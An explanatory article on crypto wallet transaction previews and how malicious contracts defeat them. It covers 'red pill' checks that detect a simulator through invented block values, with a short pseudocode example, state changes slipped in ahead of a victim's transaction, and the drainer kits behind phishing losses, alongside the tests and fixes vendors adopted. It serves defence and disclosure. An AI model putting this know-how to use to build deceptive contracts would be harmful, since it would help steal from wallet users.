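# Transaction simulation in crypto wallets and how malicious contracts evade it

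## How a wallet previews a transaction

Transaction simulation is a trial run of a blockchain transaction against a copy of the blockchain's data, without sending the transaction. Many crypto wallets run a simulation whenever a website asks the user to sign a transaction. They show the result as a preview, which usually lists how much of each token is expected to leave or enter the wallet, and the user then decides whether to sign. No bank or card company can reverse a transaction once it is on the blockchain, so for many thefts the preview is the victim's last chance to notice. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of software that makes blockchain transactions on its own, calls preview and simulation "the last defensive layer before irrevocable execution".

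Some thieves have learned to make the preview differ from what happens on the blockchain. A malicious contract can detect the trial run and act harmlessly until it is over. The contract's owner can also change it after the preview. Or a website can request a signature that hands over control of the account without moving any balance.

### Accounts, contracts and calls

An account on Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, is an address with a balance of ether (ETH), the network's currency. A private key, a long secret number, controls an ordinary user's account. The wallet is the phone app or browser extension that stores this key and uses it to sign transactions.

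A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It has its own address and data, and it runs when a transaction calls it. Most tokens are smart contracts. USDC, a token that trades at about one US dollar, is essentially a contract with a table of addresses and amounts. If Alice owns 5,000 USDC, the table lists 5,000 next to her address. Her wallet contains the key that lets her call the contract and change her row, not the tokens themselves.

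A transaction is a signed message with a recipient address, an amount of ETH (often zero) and, when the recipient is a contract, input data that encodes the function to run and its inputs. Zengo's *Web3 Transaction Simulation* (2025), a white paper from a wallet maker, describes transactions sent to contracts as remote procedure calls, i.e. requests to run a function on another machine. When Alice signs such a call, the outcome depends on what the contract's code does with her inputs at the moment it runs, and Zengo considers it almost impossible to work that out by analysis for functions in general. Running the code also uses gas, the unit in which Ethereum meters computation. Alice pays for the gas even if a check in the code fails and the transaction reverts, which cancels its other effects.

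On Solana, another large blockchain, a transaction is a list of instructions. Each instruction calls a program (Solana's term for a smart contract) and lists the accounts that the program may read or change. The instructions run in order, and if one fails, none takes effect.

Few users write a transaction's input data by hand. The wallet can write it for a plain token transfer, because most tokens follow ERC-20, a standard that gives their functions the same names. For nearly everything else, users rely on a dapp, a website that proposes transactions for their wallet to sign. The dapp encodes the user's choices as a transaction and passes it to the wallet, which sends it after the user signs.

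Zengo contrasts this with Bitcoin, where a user had to trust a wallet and a blockchain and had years to get to know both. A dapp may be a site the user opened two minutes ago. Its button can read "Claim reward" while the transaction sends the user's savings to a stranger. This can happen even on a genuine site. In the BadgerDAO theft, which Zengo cites, hackers altered the dapp's web pages, targeted its wealthy users and took $120 million.

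Much of this theft relies on approvals, which are an ordinary part of using a dapp. An exchange contract can't move Alice's USDC by itself, because only the USDC contract can change the table of balances. So before she trades, Alice calls USDC's approve function, naming a spender (the exchange) and a limit. The spender can then move her USDC up to that limit at any time, without another signature from her. Dapps often propose an unlimited amount to spare the user a second approval later. For NFTs, tokens that are each one of a kind, setApprovalForAll lets the spender move everything the user owns in a collection. An approval doesn't move any tokens itself, but if the spender is a thief's address, the thief can empty the balance a second or a year later.

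### A swap, step by step

Suppose Alice wants to sell 3,000 USDC for WETH, a token version of ether, on an exchange that consists of a smart contract and a pool of both tokens. The pool holds 300,000 USDC and 100 WETH. The exchange sets its price by a common rule: the two amounts, multiplied together, must come to the same number after a trade as before it. Here that number is 30,000,000. Alice's payment would raise the USDC side to 303,000, so the WETH side must fall to 30,000,000 / 303,000 = 99.0099, and she gets the difference, 0.9901 WETH. (A real exchange also takes a small fee, which the sum leaves out.)

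She has already approved the exchange to spend 3,000 USDC. The dapp now proposes a call to the exchange's swap function to sell 3,000 USDC for at least 0.98 WETH by 12:20. The wallet has the call simulated before showing her a confirm button.

1. **Take the proposed call.** The wallet passes the unsigned transaction to a simulator, with Alice's address as the sender. The simulator is often not on her device. MetaMask, one of the most widely used Ethereum wallets, runs it on a central server of its own, according to MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?*.
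2. **Load recent state.** State means all balances, contract code and stored contract data at one moment, and the usual choice is the latest block. In that state the pool has its 300,000 USDC and 100 WETH.
3. **Choose a block environment.** A contract can read certain values about the block and the transaction, such as the time, the address of the block's producer and the gas price. The block that will contain Alice's transaction does not exist yet, so the simulator has to fill these values in.
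4. **Execute.** The simulator runs the exchange's code. The code compares the time with the deadline, works out 0.9901 WETH, compares that with the minimum of 0.98, and calls the two token contracts to move the tokens.
5. **Collect the events.** Contracts can write entries, known as events, to a log. By the ERC-20 standard a token contract writes a Transfer event when tokens move and an Approval event when an owner approves a spender. The swap produces two Transfer events, one for 3,000 USDC from Alice to the pool and one for 0.9901 WETH from the pool to Alice.
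6. **Show the balance changes.** The wallet adds up what left Alice's account and what arrived, converts the raw units (the USDC contract counts in millionths of a token) and displays −3,000 USDC and +0.9901 WETH.

The fifth step assumes that a contract's events accurately report token transfers. According to Zengo, mainstream simulators read the result from the standard events, but each contract writes its own events. A malicious contract can therefore write a Transfer event for tokens that never moved. Some early tokens, including CryptoKitties, predate the final standard and need special handling.

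A simulation can read balances directly instead of relying on events. *Why Trick Me* (2023), a study of scam tokens that people can buy but not resell, simulated three calls in sequence: read the buyer's balance of a valuable token, sell the suspect token for it, and read the balance again. False events from the suspect contract don't affect the result, because the balance comes from the valuable token's contract. This method requires knowing beforehand which balance to read, but events also reveal token movements that nobody thought to look for, so wallets have good reason to collect them.

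### The standard calls

Wallets and node operators can rely on a standard set of requests that Ethereum nodes answer. The simplest one for previewing a transaction is eth_call, which runs one call against a chosen state and returns either the function's output or an error. It doesn't list events or balance changes, so for Alice's swap it might return only the number 0.9901.

A newer request, eth_simulateV1, runs a sequence of calls, each starting from the state the previous one left. If Alice has not yet approved the exchange, a simulation of the swap alone would fail, but eth_simulateV1 can run the approval first and then the swap. According to the documentation of Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, the result has one entry per simulated block, with the results of the calls inside. These results include the events, which *The JSON-RPC Method eth_simulateV1 is now available on multiple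 networks* lists among the additions to eth_call.

ETH is not a token contract, so it moves without a Transfer event, and a simulator that looked only at events would miss it. Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1* specification has an option that logs ETH movements as token transfers, under a placeholder address made of the letter e repeated forty times. It also lets the caller set the block's number, time, fee recipient (the block producer's address), base fee and random value, and replace the balance, code or stored data of any account. Whoever runs the simulation therefore controls the block and account data that a contract reads.

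Traces are the most detailed output. Chainstack's *Reading EVM traces with callTracer and prestateTracer* describes two tracers built into Geth, a widely used program for running an Ethereum node. The callTracer tool returns every contract call, in order, as a nested tree, with the reason for any revert, and prestateTracer returns the state that the transaction read or changed. In Alice's trace, the call to the exchange would be at the root, and the calls to the two token contracts would branch from it.

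Simulation companies use their own methods to turn these outputs into a line such as "−3,000 USDC". Tenderly's *eth_simulateV1* documentation, for instance, directs developers who want decoded events, traces and balance changes to two Tenderly methods instead of the standard one. *Transaction Simulation Story*, on the blog AI x Crypto Systems, sensibly concludes that a wallet should not present such a summary as Ethereum's own output.

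### Where the preview and the outcome can part

The result of a transaction can be written as f(T, S, E), where T is the transaction, S is the state, E is the block environment, and f is the set of rules by which Ethereum executes a transaction. The simulator loads a state S0, fills in an environment E0, and computes the preview f(T, S0, E0). When the blockchain later executes the same transaction, the state is S1 and the environment is E1, so the actual result is f(T, S1, E1).

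preview = f(T, S0, E0)

outcome = f(T, S1, E1)

The function f is the same in both lines, and it is exact because thousands of nodes run every transaction separately and must all get the same result. A simulator given the right state and environment will therefore get that result too. *TxT* (2023) presents a testing tool that relies on this property. The tool runs a transaction against Ethereum's current state without sending it, then determines whether the real transaction would follow an identical execution path. If it can't establish this, it marks the transaction as untestable. If the state has changed since the test, the user can test again. The only difficulty is getting the inputs right, because when Alice signs, nobody knows which transactions will run before hers, and usually nobody knows exactly when hers will run.

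The pool's state can change between the preview and the swap. Suppose another trader spends 900 USDC in the same pool just before Alice's swap. The pool then holds 300,900 USDC and 99.7009 WETH, and Alice gets 0.9842 WETH instead of 0.9901. That is still above her minimum, so the swap goes through. If the other trader spends 6,000 USDC, Alice would get only 0.9518 WETH, so the exchange's check fails and the transaction reverts. She keeps her USDC but loses the gas fee. Ordinary trading can cause either change, but a thief can also arrange one on purpose. *WalletProbe* (2025), a test of browser wallets, found that all ten extensions offering simulation were exposed to this, because each simulated one transaction alone, without accounting for another that would run earlier in the same block.

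Alice's minimum is part of T, so she signs it, and the exchange's code enforces it against S1, whatever S1 turns out to be. In this one respect, she has signed a condition on the outcome. The minimum protects her only because the exchange is honest. A thief's contract could accept the same input, 0.98, and ignore it.

The environment can also differ between simulation and execution without any malicious intent. A transaction may pass a deadline check when the simulator sets the time to 12:05, but if Alice waits to confirm and it executes at 12:25, after the deadline, it reverts. Legitimate contracts often read the time, so a wallet can't treat every contract that does so as suspicious. Malicious contracts exploit differences in the environment through a "red pill", a value or instruction that reveals that the contract is running in a simulation.

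A preview can also mislead when S and E match perfectly, if the display leaves out part of the result. An unlimited approval changes no balances when simulated, so a wallet that showed only balance changes would display nothing for what may be the most dangerous thing its user does all year. Zengo notes that mainstream simulators miss dapp-specific functions that produce neither a transfer nor an approval, however serious their consequences. Some signatures also don't run as transactions when the user gives them, so the simulator has nothing to execute in the usual way.

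The formula assumes that whoever computes f reports it truthfully. The blockchain security company Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) describes attackers who run or take over the nodes that supply wallets with data, then return false balances and simulation results. The contract in such a case can be genuine, because the deception is in the wallet's connection to the blockchain. Fixing the simulator's environment would not stop it.

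### What a preview does well

Despite the many ways simulation can fail, Zengo calls it an important and even mandatory tool for a modern wallet. Its view deserves some weight because the company had itself found a way to fool several simulators. Zengo argues that the more common danger is what it calls rogue dapps suggesting bad function calls to good contracts.

Suppose a website offers Alice a free token and asks her to "verify" her wallet, but the transaction behind the button calls the USDC contract to transfer 5,000 of her USDC to a thief. The USDC contract has no code to detect a simulator, and it does the same thing in the trial run as on the blockchain. The thief controls both the website's text and T, but the wallet simulates T itself, so the preview shows −5,000 USDC and nothing coming in, whatever the website has told her. To get around this, the thief would need some control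 over S, E or the display, which a plain transfer on a non-malicious token contract doesn't give him.

A simulation can reveal an approval, but the user may not understand what it means. Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* (2025) describes a phishing site that copied Collab.Land, a service that chat groups use to check that a member owns a certain token. The real service requests a wallet signature, so visitors expected one. The fake proposed a transaction giving the thieves permission to spend the visitor's USDC. The wallet displayed this request, but Check Point's researchers report that users got no warning that the site or the contracts were malicious, and they think that even experienced users might click "Approve" from habit. To help users understand approvals, Zengo wants wallets to explain the consequences and show the spender's reputation. It also thinks an approval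 to an ordinary account, rather than a contract, should be a red flag.

Wallets also use simulation to decide when to warn the user. According to MetaMask's *How to manage security alerts to protect your wallet*, the company checks on a server whether a transaction could lose the user money, combines the result with lists of known phishing sites and other signals, and labels the request a "Warning" or "Malicious". MetaMask does not guarantee that it will catch every threat, and the user can still confirm a flagged request.

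Zengo says the threats that previews handle well make up a "very large portion" of what users face, but gives no count. Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks phishing and sells protection against it to wallets, offers some supporting data. It listed the eleven wallet phishing thefts of 2025 that exceeded $1 million. Six of them, worth about $11.7 million together, used standard transfers and approvals, which a simulation can display. Three used Permit signatures, which grant an approval without a transaction from the victim, and two used a batch method that Ethereum introduced that year. The sample is small, and the list does not record what the victims' wallets showed them, but it is consistent with Zengo's claim, since most of these thefts used ordinary functions of ordinary tokens.

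### Drainers and the losses from wallet phishing

Most of the people who run these websites don't write the code themselves but rent a drainer, a kit of website scripts and contracts for tricking users into signing away their assets. Check Point Research describes a "Drainer-as-a-Service" business in which developers maintain the scripts, contracts and servers, and a customer only has to set up a phishing site and embed the script. The developers take a share, which Scam Sniffer put at 20 per cent for 2023. It attributed roughly $236 million to seven named drainers and concluded that their developers had earned at least $47 million of that.

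Shutting down a drainer service has had little lasting effect. After an investigator exposed Monkey Drainer, its operators quit and most of their customers moved to Venom. When Venom stopped, they moved on again. Inferno Drainer, the largest of 2023, announced in November that year that it was closing, but Check Point found contracts it had deployed that September still in use in 2025. Check Point counted more than 30,000 victims and at least $9 million in losses over about six months. By then the kit was using single-use contracts, which would not be on a wallet's blacklist.

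Scam Sniffer's yearly figures cover Ethereum and the blockchains that run the same kind of contract:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $295 million | $494 million | $83.85 million |
| Victims | 324,000 | 332,000 | 106,106 |
| Largest single theft | $24.05 million | $55.48 million | $6.5 million |

The 83 per cent fall in losses in 2025 is hard to interpret. Better wallet warnings may have contributed. Scam Sniffer points to the market, since losses rose and fell with trading activity and peaked with the price of ether in the third quarter. It adds that thieves may have moved to methods it cannot track, such as stealing private keys, and it treats its totals as lower bounds.

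There is no comparable drainer total for 2026. The nearest figure is from *Hack3D* (2026), by the security company CertiK, which counts $366.3 million lost to phishing in 63 incidents in the first half of the year. Four attacks on carefully chosen targets account for about 85 per cent of that, and the category is much broader than drainer websites, so comparing the figure with the table does not show that drainers' takings have quadrupled. Beosin reports that drainer gangs were active and increasingly sophisticated in the same months, but gives no total.

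These figures cover all wallet phishing. They include users who had no preview, users who approved the transaction despite a correct one, and users whose preview was false, and none of the companies reports the last group separately. Scam Sniffer's review of 2024, *Web3 Phishing Attacks*, lists "deceiving wallet simulation results" as one of four methods drainers use to get past wallet security, but gives no figure for it. Another method on the list is fake CAPTCHA pages that keep automated scanners away from the phishing site.

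## ZenGo's red pill tests of 2023

In early 2023, researchers at Zengo tested the simulators in several leading wallets and security tools. Almost all of them had at least one flaw that let a malicious contract detect when it was being simulated. The contract could then make the simulation show a profit that the user would not receive from the real transaction.

Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* traces the red pill technique to desktop security. Antivirus makers, like wallet makers, can't reliably tell from a program's code what it will do, so they run suspicious files in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that imitates a real computer, and watch what happens. Malware writers responded with programs that check for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find any. Such a check is called a red pill, after the pill in *The Matrix* that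 shows the hero he is living in a simulation. Wallet makers had copied the sandbox approach, so the researchers looked for red pills that a smart contract could use.

### The values a simulator must invent

A malicious contract can find few clues in the blockchain state that it is being simulated, because the simulator copies that state from a real block. Zengo's researchers reviewed the instructions of Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, and chose its "special variables", which let a contract read the block environment.

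The simulator has to fill in these values before the block exists, and the hardware wallet maker Ledger calls that block unpredictable in *The millennium problem*. On Ethereum, it isn't clear in advance whose address will appear as the block producer's. Specialists called builders can assemble a block for the validator, the network participant whose turn it is to propose one. The builder may enter either the validator's address or its own, according to Flashbots' *Builder Payments to Block Proposers*. The fee may also change, since many wallets let the user edit it after seeing the preview.

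Zengo points out that these variables can take many values and none is the "correct" one, so a developer may be tempted to fill in a constant. An ordinary token transfer gives the same result whatever the constant is, so routine testing may never expose the shortcut. Tenderly, which sells simulation, reports in *How to Protect Wallet Users From the Red Pill Attack* that simulations usually leave these variables at zero. A thief who learns the constant can write a contract that checks for it.

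### Ten cents for thirty dollars

Zengo demonstrated the attack against Coinbase Wallet on Polygon, a network that runs Ethereum-style contracts and whose currency was then called MATIC. The contract used an instruction named COINBASE, which returns the address of the block producer. The instruction is unrelated to the company Coinbase, although TechTarget's *ZenGo finds transaction simulation flaw in Coinbase, others* attributes it to the company. Coinbase Wallet's simulator had no block producer, so it returned the zero address, which is all zeros. On the real network, the instruction returned an actual producer's address.

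The malicious contract asked users to send it some MATIC. Its behaviour came down to one branch:

```
if block_producer == zero_address: send 0.016 WETH to the user
else: keep the user's MATIC and send nothing
```

Suppose Alice visits a website that proposes sending 0.1 MATIC, worth about ten cents, to this contract. Her wallet's simulator moves the 0.1 MATIC from her account to the contract and runs the contract's code with the block producer set to zero. The condition is true, so the contract sends her 0.016 WETH, worth about $30. The wallet displays −0.1 MATIC and +0.016 WETH, a return of roughly 300 times her money.

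After Alice signs the transaction, a real producer includes it in a block, and COINBASE returns that producer's address. The condition is false, so the contract keeps her 0.1 MATIC and she receives nothing.

In terms of f(T, S, E), the transaction T and the state S can be identical in the two runs, with only the environment E differing. The simulator computed f correctly for the environment it had. The preview was also right about Alice's payment, because the 0.1 MATIC is part of the transaction she signed. The 0.016 WETH depended entirely on which branch the contract took, since T doesn't specify it.

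The bait costs the thief very little. If the simulated payout comes from the genuine WETH contract, the malicious contract must own at least 0.016 WETH (about $30), or the transfer would fail. But the malicious contract never pays out on the real network, so the same $30 can appear in every victim's preview.

### The vulnerable products and their fixes

Headlines concentrated on Coinbase Wallet, as in Vumetric's *Coinbase Wallet 'Red Pill' flaw allowed attacks to evade detection* (2023), which appeared that March. TechTarget gives the longer list:

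- Coinbase Wallet and Rabby, both wallets;
- Pocket Universe and Fire, browser extensions that check a transaction before it reaches the wallet;
- Blowfish, which supplied simulation to other companies' wallets;
- one further extension, which Zengo did not name.

Zengo did not publish how many products it had inspected, so its list shows that the mistake was common but gives no failure rate. Zengo also had a commercial interest in the result, since it competed with some of these wallets and was weeks away from launching its own simulation feature, built with the infrastructure company Alchemy. But the vendors' reactions are good evidence that the flaws were real. Most of them quickly changed their products, and some paid Zengo bug bounties, including more than one from Coinbase. Zengo wrote at the start of its post that the issues were fixed, but noted beside its table of products that the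 unnamed extension was still vulnerable.

The fix was to replace the constants with realistic values. Zengo suggested using the last block's producer as the block producer and the fee the user had selected as the gas price. Tenderly uses the same defence and claims that its simulations never rely on default values, but fill in data from the actual blockchain.

Zengo calls these fixes "relatively straightforward", but they may be harder on Polygon. In *Polygon V2 (Spark SQL) `miner` & `nonce`*, a bug report to the blockchain data service Dune, Ju pointed out that the producer column in Dune's table of Polygon blocks contained zeros. A simulator that copied the producer from a source like this would again use the zero address. Polygon nodes have a separate request, documented in MetaMask's *bor_getAuthor*, that takes a block number and returns the address of the block's author. A developer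 applying Zengo's advice on Polygon might therefore have to know about a request that Ethereum doesn't have.

### How far realistic values go

With the fix in place, the demonstration contract would read a real block producer's address during simulation. It would then take the second branch, and the wallet would display −0.1 MATIC with nothing coming in. This defeats the published attack, but the simulator still lacks the address of the next block's producer.

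Polygon's own rules allow a rough estimate of how often the last block's producer is the right guess. In early 2023 one producer made a fixed run of blocks before another took over. CoinDesk's *Polygon's Blockchain to Undergo Hard Fork* (2023) reported a plan to cut the run from 64 blocks to 16, and Polygon put the new length at about 32 seconds. Suppose the preview comes at a random point in a run of 16, the transaction executes k blocks later, and the next run belongs to someone else. The chance that the producer is still the same is then

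(16 − k) / 16, for k up to 16.

If the transaction executes in the very next block, the guess is right 15 times out of 16, or 94 per cent. If Alice reads the preview for twenty seconds first, about ten blocks go by and the chance falls to 6 in 16, or 38 per cent. Under the old rule, the chance would have been 54 in 64, or 84 per cent. Polygon has since changed its system again. The Block's *Polygon activates Rio upgrade to revamp block production, speed up network* describes a design in which one producer proposes blocks for longer spans while others stand by, so the last producer should now be a better guess. The accuracy of this fix therefore depends on a network rule that wallet developers don't control.

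The user's chosen fee has a similar problem. The gas price is made up of a base fee, which the network adjusts from block to block, and a tip, which the user sets. The same 2023 upgrade reduced the largest change in Polygon's base fee from 12.5 per cent per block to 6.25 per cent. If the base fee is 100 units and Alice offers a tip of 30, the simulator would use a gas price of 130. One block later, the actual price could be anything from 123.75 to 136.25. A simulated price of 130 is plausible, unlike a price of zero, but often slightly wrong.

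These errors don't affect most transactions, because the contract never reads the values. But they can matter even when nobody is trying to cheat. For example, an honest raffle might pay a prize if the block producer's address ends in an even digit. A simulator that uses the last producer's address may show a win, but the ticket may lose because someone else produces the block. In *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, a talk at an Ethereum developers' conference, Persson (2024) drew on two years of simulating users' transactions. More than a year after Zengo's fixes, Persson still listed randomness and contracts that behave differently on the blockchain among the possible causes of wrong previews.

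Realistic values do make the thief's test less reliable. In Zengo's demonstration, the test for zero was always true in the simulator and never true on Polygon. A test that relies on a realistic value will sometimes give the wrong answer, and either kind of error hurts the thief. If the contract treats the simulation as the real network, the preview shows the victim a loss. If it treats the real network as a simulation, it pays out the bait.

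The fix also has to cover every variable on every network, and it is easy to miss one. *WalletProbe* found in 2025 that MetaMask and Rabby still simulated Ethereum transactions with a gas price of zero. Tenderly lets wallets override the block environment with their own values and argues that this makes simulation inherently more secure, which seems too strong. An override helps a wallet that has a better value to supply, but if the wallet supplies a constant, a malicious contract can again use that value to detect the simulation.

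Another possible approach is to restrict what the code may do. Zengo mentions in passing that smart accounts, accounts controlled by contract code, would need extra protection against red pills. Nodes that handle transactions for these accounts first run the account's validation code, which decides whether to accept a transaction and pay for it. If the code passes this check but fails on the blockchain, the nodes may not be paid for their work. *ERC-7562* (Weiss, Tirosh and colleagues, 2023) proposes limits on validation code to prevent this, and nodes can refuse code that breaks these limits. A wallet can't impose such limits on the contracts its users call. MetaMask later tried a third approach, having the blockchain itself enforce the preview.

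### Why a false preview can be worse than none

Zengo claims that victims of this attack "would have been better off without this wrong simulation". It argues that a malicious contract, unlike a genuine token contract, normally controls none of the user's assets, so the attacker must first persuade the user to send something. A payment in the network's own currency is easy to see even without a simulation.

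Without a preview, Alice would see a request to send 0.1 MATIC to an unfamiliar contract. Her only reason to expect anything back would be the promise on the website. The faulty simulator displays the promised return in her own wallet, which she has used for years and has reason to trust, so the thief no longer has to make the website convincing.

This seems right for the attack that Zengo demonstrated, but it doesn't follow that wallets should drop simulation, because the same simulator would still expose thefts that go through a genuine token contract. The demonstrated contract could keep the MATIC that Alice sent, but it couldn't take her other tokens unless she had already approved it to spend them. If she had, the contract could use a red pill to hide a withdrawal, which is worse than inventing a payment. It would leave her tokens alone in the simulation and take them on the blockchain.

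Nobody has measured how much the false figure adds to a thief's success. Zengo's demonstration showed that the wallet would display the figure, but not how many users would believe it. Some users would have sent the money because they trusted the website, and others would have distrusted a 300-fold return wherever it appeared.

Tal Be'ery, Zengo's co-founder and chief technical officer, told TechTarget that the company had found no evidence of real attacks using the method, though someone had contacted it after publication to say they might have seen one. Tenderly writes about the cause of "most Red Pill attacks" as though there had been many, but does not identify any. The best early evidence of use is WalletProbe's later count of 26 suspect contracts from 2024.

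### The white paper of 2025

Zengo received a grant to continue the work from the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. When announcing the grant, Zengo promised a white paper and a public "shooting range" where vendors and users could try the attacks on their own simulators. The paper was to cover which threats simulation can address, possible exploits and countermeasures, testing methods, and the results for individual vendors.

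Zengo published the white paper in February 2025, almost two years after the original disclosure. An appendix lists the Ethereum instructions that the researchers thought might be useful as red pills. The most useful addition is a public test, a contract that Zengo put on Ethereum's main network with functions that correspond to the instructions it tested. Zengo also released the code. Wallet developers can call these functions through their own product and check whether the preview matches what the blockchain does, without having to build a malicious contract or wait for an outside researcher to find the flaw.

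The test covers only the instructions that Zengo chose, and a simulator that passes on Ethereum may still fail on another network. Zengo's own demonstration, for example, depended on the value a simulator used for the block producer on Polygon. Developers can deploy the published code on other networks, but they may not think to do so.

Other parts of the paper add less. Its account of the vulnerable products largely repeats the 2023 post and does not mention a second round of tests. The grant announcement had also promised to explore attacks that exploit the time between the preview and the real transaction, but the paper covers this delay in one short paragraph. Its example is an exchange rate that changes in the meantime, which can happen without an attacker.

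The paper advises wallet makers to test their simulators against the public contract and to combine simulation with other checks. It also recommends a "battle tested" simulation service over one built in-house. This is reasonable because a specialist can repair a flaw once for all its customers, but a flaw in the specialist's service also affects all of them. Blowfish, one of the vulnerable products in 2023, was such a service, so wallet makers that buy simulation still need to run the test themselves.

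Zengo advises users to choose a wallet that includes simulation, but not to let it replace common sense. It warns that an offer that looks too good to be true probably is, even when the wallet raises no alert. An offer of thirty dollars for ten cents would be an example.

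## WalletProbe's test of 39 wallet extensions

Unlike Zengo's list of vulnerable products, *WalletProbe* reports how many products were tested: 39 browser extensions, of which 34 were wallets and five were security checkers. Ten of the 39 offered simulation. All ten could show a wrong preview if another transaction ran earlier in the same block, but only MetaMask and Rabby showed previews that depended on values the simulator had guessed.

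### How the test worked

WalletProbe acts as a malicious dapp. It alters part of a transaction and sends the result to each extension, much as software testers feed a program slightly damaged files to see which ones it mishandles. Wallets have no common output format that a program can read, so WalletProbe uses text recognition to read the preview on the extension's screen. It then compares the preview with what the transaction does.

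Reading the screen catches errors that a test of the simulator alone would miss, such as when the simulator computes a loss correctly but the wallet doesn't show it to the user.

The tests raised 158 alerts, about four per extension, and some of the alerts were false positives. The researchers identified 13 attack vectors, or distinct ways to exploit an extension. The number of alerts is a poor measure of how dangerous any one wallet is, since a design that many wallets share can raise an alert in each of them. The researchers reported the problems to the vendors, and MetaMask and Rabby adopted a remedy for the guessed values.

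### Another transaction gets there first

Suppose a website offers Alice 0.5 WETH for a deposit of 0.01 ETH. The site's contract stores a setting, "paying", which is on when her wallet simulates the transaction. The wallet displays −0.01 ETH and +0.5 WETH, and she signs.

Alice's transaction now waits, usually in a public queue called the mempool, for a builder to put it in a block. The thief sees it there and sends a transaction that turns the setting off, with a higher tip so a builder will place it ahead of hers. Both go into the same block, but the thief's runs first, so the contract keeps Alice's 0.01 ETH and pays her nothing. The thief can then turn the setting on again for the next visitor's preview.

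This attack doesn't need a red pill, because it changes the state between the preview and the real transaction. (Drainers have also changed contracts in this gap without needing a place in the same block.)

A simulator could use eth_simulateV1 to run the transactions in the mempool before the user's own. But the thief can wait for Alice's signature before creating the transaction that cheats her, so it doesn't exist when the wallet prepares the preview. The thief can also send it directly to a builder, so that it never appears in the mempool. The ten-out-of-ten result therefore reflects a limit of simulating before the user signs, rather than ten separate bugs that vendors could each fix.

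### Previews that depended on a guess

Among the ten extensions with simulation, only MetaMask and Rabby showed previews that depended on guessed values, with seven such cases in all. For example, both guessed a gas price of zero on Ethereum.

Zero is a particularly bad guess for the gas price. Ethereum's London upgrade changed the fee rules in August 2021. To find out whether transactions with a negligible fee could still get into a block, *TxT* examined more than 111 million transactions from after the upgrade. The lowest gas price among them was about 1.4 billionths of an ETH per unit of gas, so a contract that checks for a gas price of zero would have identified the simulator without mistaking any of those transactions for a simulation.

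MetaMask has since added the gas limit, gas fees and default block values to the request it sends to its simulator, in a code change merged in June 2025 (matthewwalsh0, 2025). The new code also subtracts the cost of gas from the ETH change in the preview. The description of the code change doesn't mention WalletProbe, and the default block values are an improvement only if they are realistic.

### Twenty-six suspicious contracts

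Zengo had found no evidence that thieves were using red pills. WalletProbe looked for them in contracts from January to November 2024 and found 26 contracts with a suspicious branch in their code. These had about 108 transactions each, or roughly 2,800 in total.

They also give a loss figure of $60,000, but the wording leaves it unclear whether this is the loss per contract or the total. The difference is large:

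| If $60,000 is | Total loss | Average per transaction |
|---|---|---|
| the total for all 26 contracts | $60,000 | about $21 |
| the loss per contract | $1.56 million | about $560 |

Red pills would be a small part of wallet phishing in 2024 on either reading. Scam Sniffer's total for that year was $494 million, so the 26 contracts would account for about 0.01 per cent of it on the first reading and 0.3 per cent on the second. The averages are rough, because some of the 2,800 transactions may be the thieves' own.

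A suspicious branch proves that a contract can behave differently in a simulator, but not that its owner meant to cheat anyone. A legitimate raffle may read the block producer's address, and trading bots read it to pay the producer. A legitimate contract may even check for a simulator deliberately, so that nobody can run a function on the blockchain that is meant only for trial runs. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a branch that pays the user when the gas price is zero and keeps the money otherwise.

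The code also can't show what the victims saw. Some may have used a wallet without simulation, or one whose simulator the contract failed to detect, and sent the money because they believed the website. Investigators could get stronger evidence by replaying a victim's transaction in the wallet's simulator, using the blockchain data and simulator settings from the day of the transaction, and comparing the preview with the recorded outcome. To do this, they would need to find out which wallet the victim used.

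The true figure could also be higher than 26, because a search for known patterns will miss a check that a thief writes in an unfamiliar way or puts in a second contract that the first one calls.

### Hiding the preview

MetaMask and Rabby's remedy is to hide the preview when the result depends on unpredictable values. This applies Zengo's argument that some victims would have been better off without a simulation, but only to transactions where the simulation is unreliable. It should work against Zengo's own demonstration even if the simulator guesses the block producer poorly, because the wallet only has to detect that the result depends on that guess.

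But a thief may want the wallet to hide the preview. Suppose a website asks Alice to sign a batch that first approves a thief's contract to spend her USDC and then calls that contract, which takes 5,000 USDC. A normal simulation would expose the loss. The thief could instead write the contract to take either 5,000 or 4,999 USDC, depending on whether the block producer's address ends in an even digit. The wallet then couldn't predict the exact amount, and if it applied the rule literally, it would hide the loss from Alice. A safer wallet would run the transaction with several plausible values and show the worst result, or at least warn Alice that the preview is missing.

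Users also need to know what a missing preview means. Rabby tells users that simulation shows exactly how many tokens will leave the wallet, and its help page on the feature doesn't mention hidden previews. MetaMask's help page doesn't either, though it warns that simulations that run only off-chain remain vulnerable to red pills.

The remedy also doesn't stop a thief who changes the contract's stored data by getting a transaction in first. Almost every useful contract has stored data that someone can change, so a wallet that hid the preview in all such cases would have few left to show. MetaMask has added a partial check. It simulates a transaction again if the security provider marks it as malicious or if the simulated ETH change doesn't match the amount in the transaction, then records whether the result has changed. This can reveal a change between the two runs, but not one that comes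 after both. The check would also miss a red pill, because both runs take place in a simulator.

### TxT's stricter rule

*TxT*, the testing tool from 2023, had already proposed separating predictable transactions from unpredictable ones. It lists eight Ethereum instructions that can make a result impossible to guarantee in advance. Seven return the block's hash, number, producer, gas limit, difficulty or time, or the transaction's gas price. The eighth returns an account's balance, which matters if the account belongs to neither the sender nor the recipient. TxT guarantees a preview only if the transaction uses none of the eight.

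The rule is easy to apply, and 86.27 per cent of 1.3 billion Ethereum transactions up to November 2021 passed it. TxT can warn of a known type of weakness in about three-quarters of the others, and it rejects the rest, which make up 3.5 per cent of the total. The researchers therefore say that TxT can verify 96.5 per cent of transactions. That seems generous, since the figure includes the roughly 10 per cent that get a warning instead of a guaranteed preview.

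A wallet that hid every preview failing this rule would have hidden about one in seven. It would hide the preview of Alice's ordinary swap, because the exchange reads the time to enforce her deadline. The wallet remedy handles this better because it checks whether the result depends on the value, not just whether the code reads it. TxT suggests a similar refinement. It found that many conditions on the block number become permanently true or false after a certain block, so they no longer make the result uncertain.

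The list of eight also omits an instruction, added in the London upgrade, that returns the block's base fee. A contract could use that instruction as a red pill and still pass.

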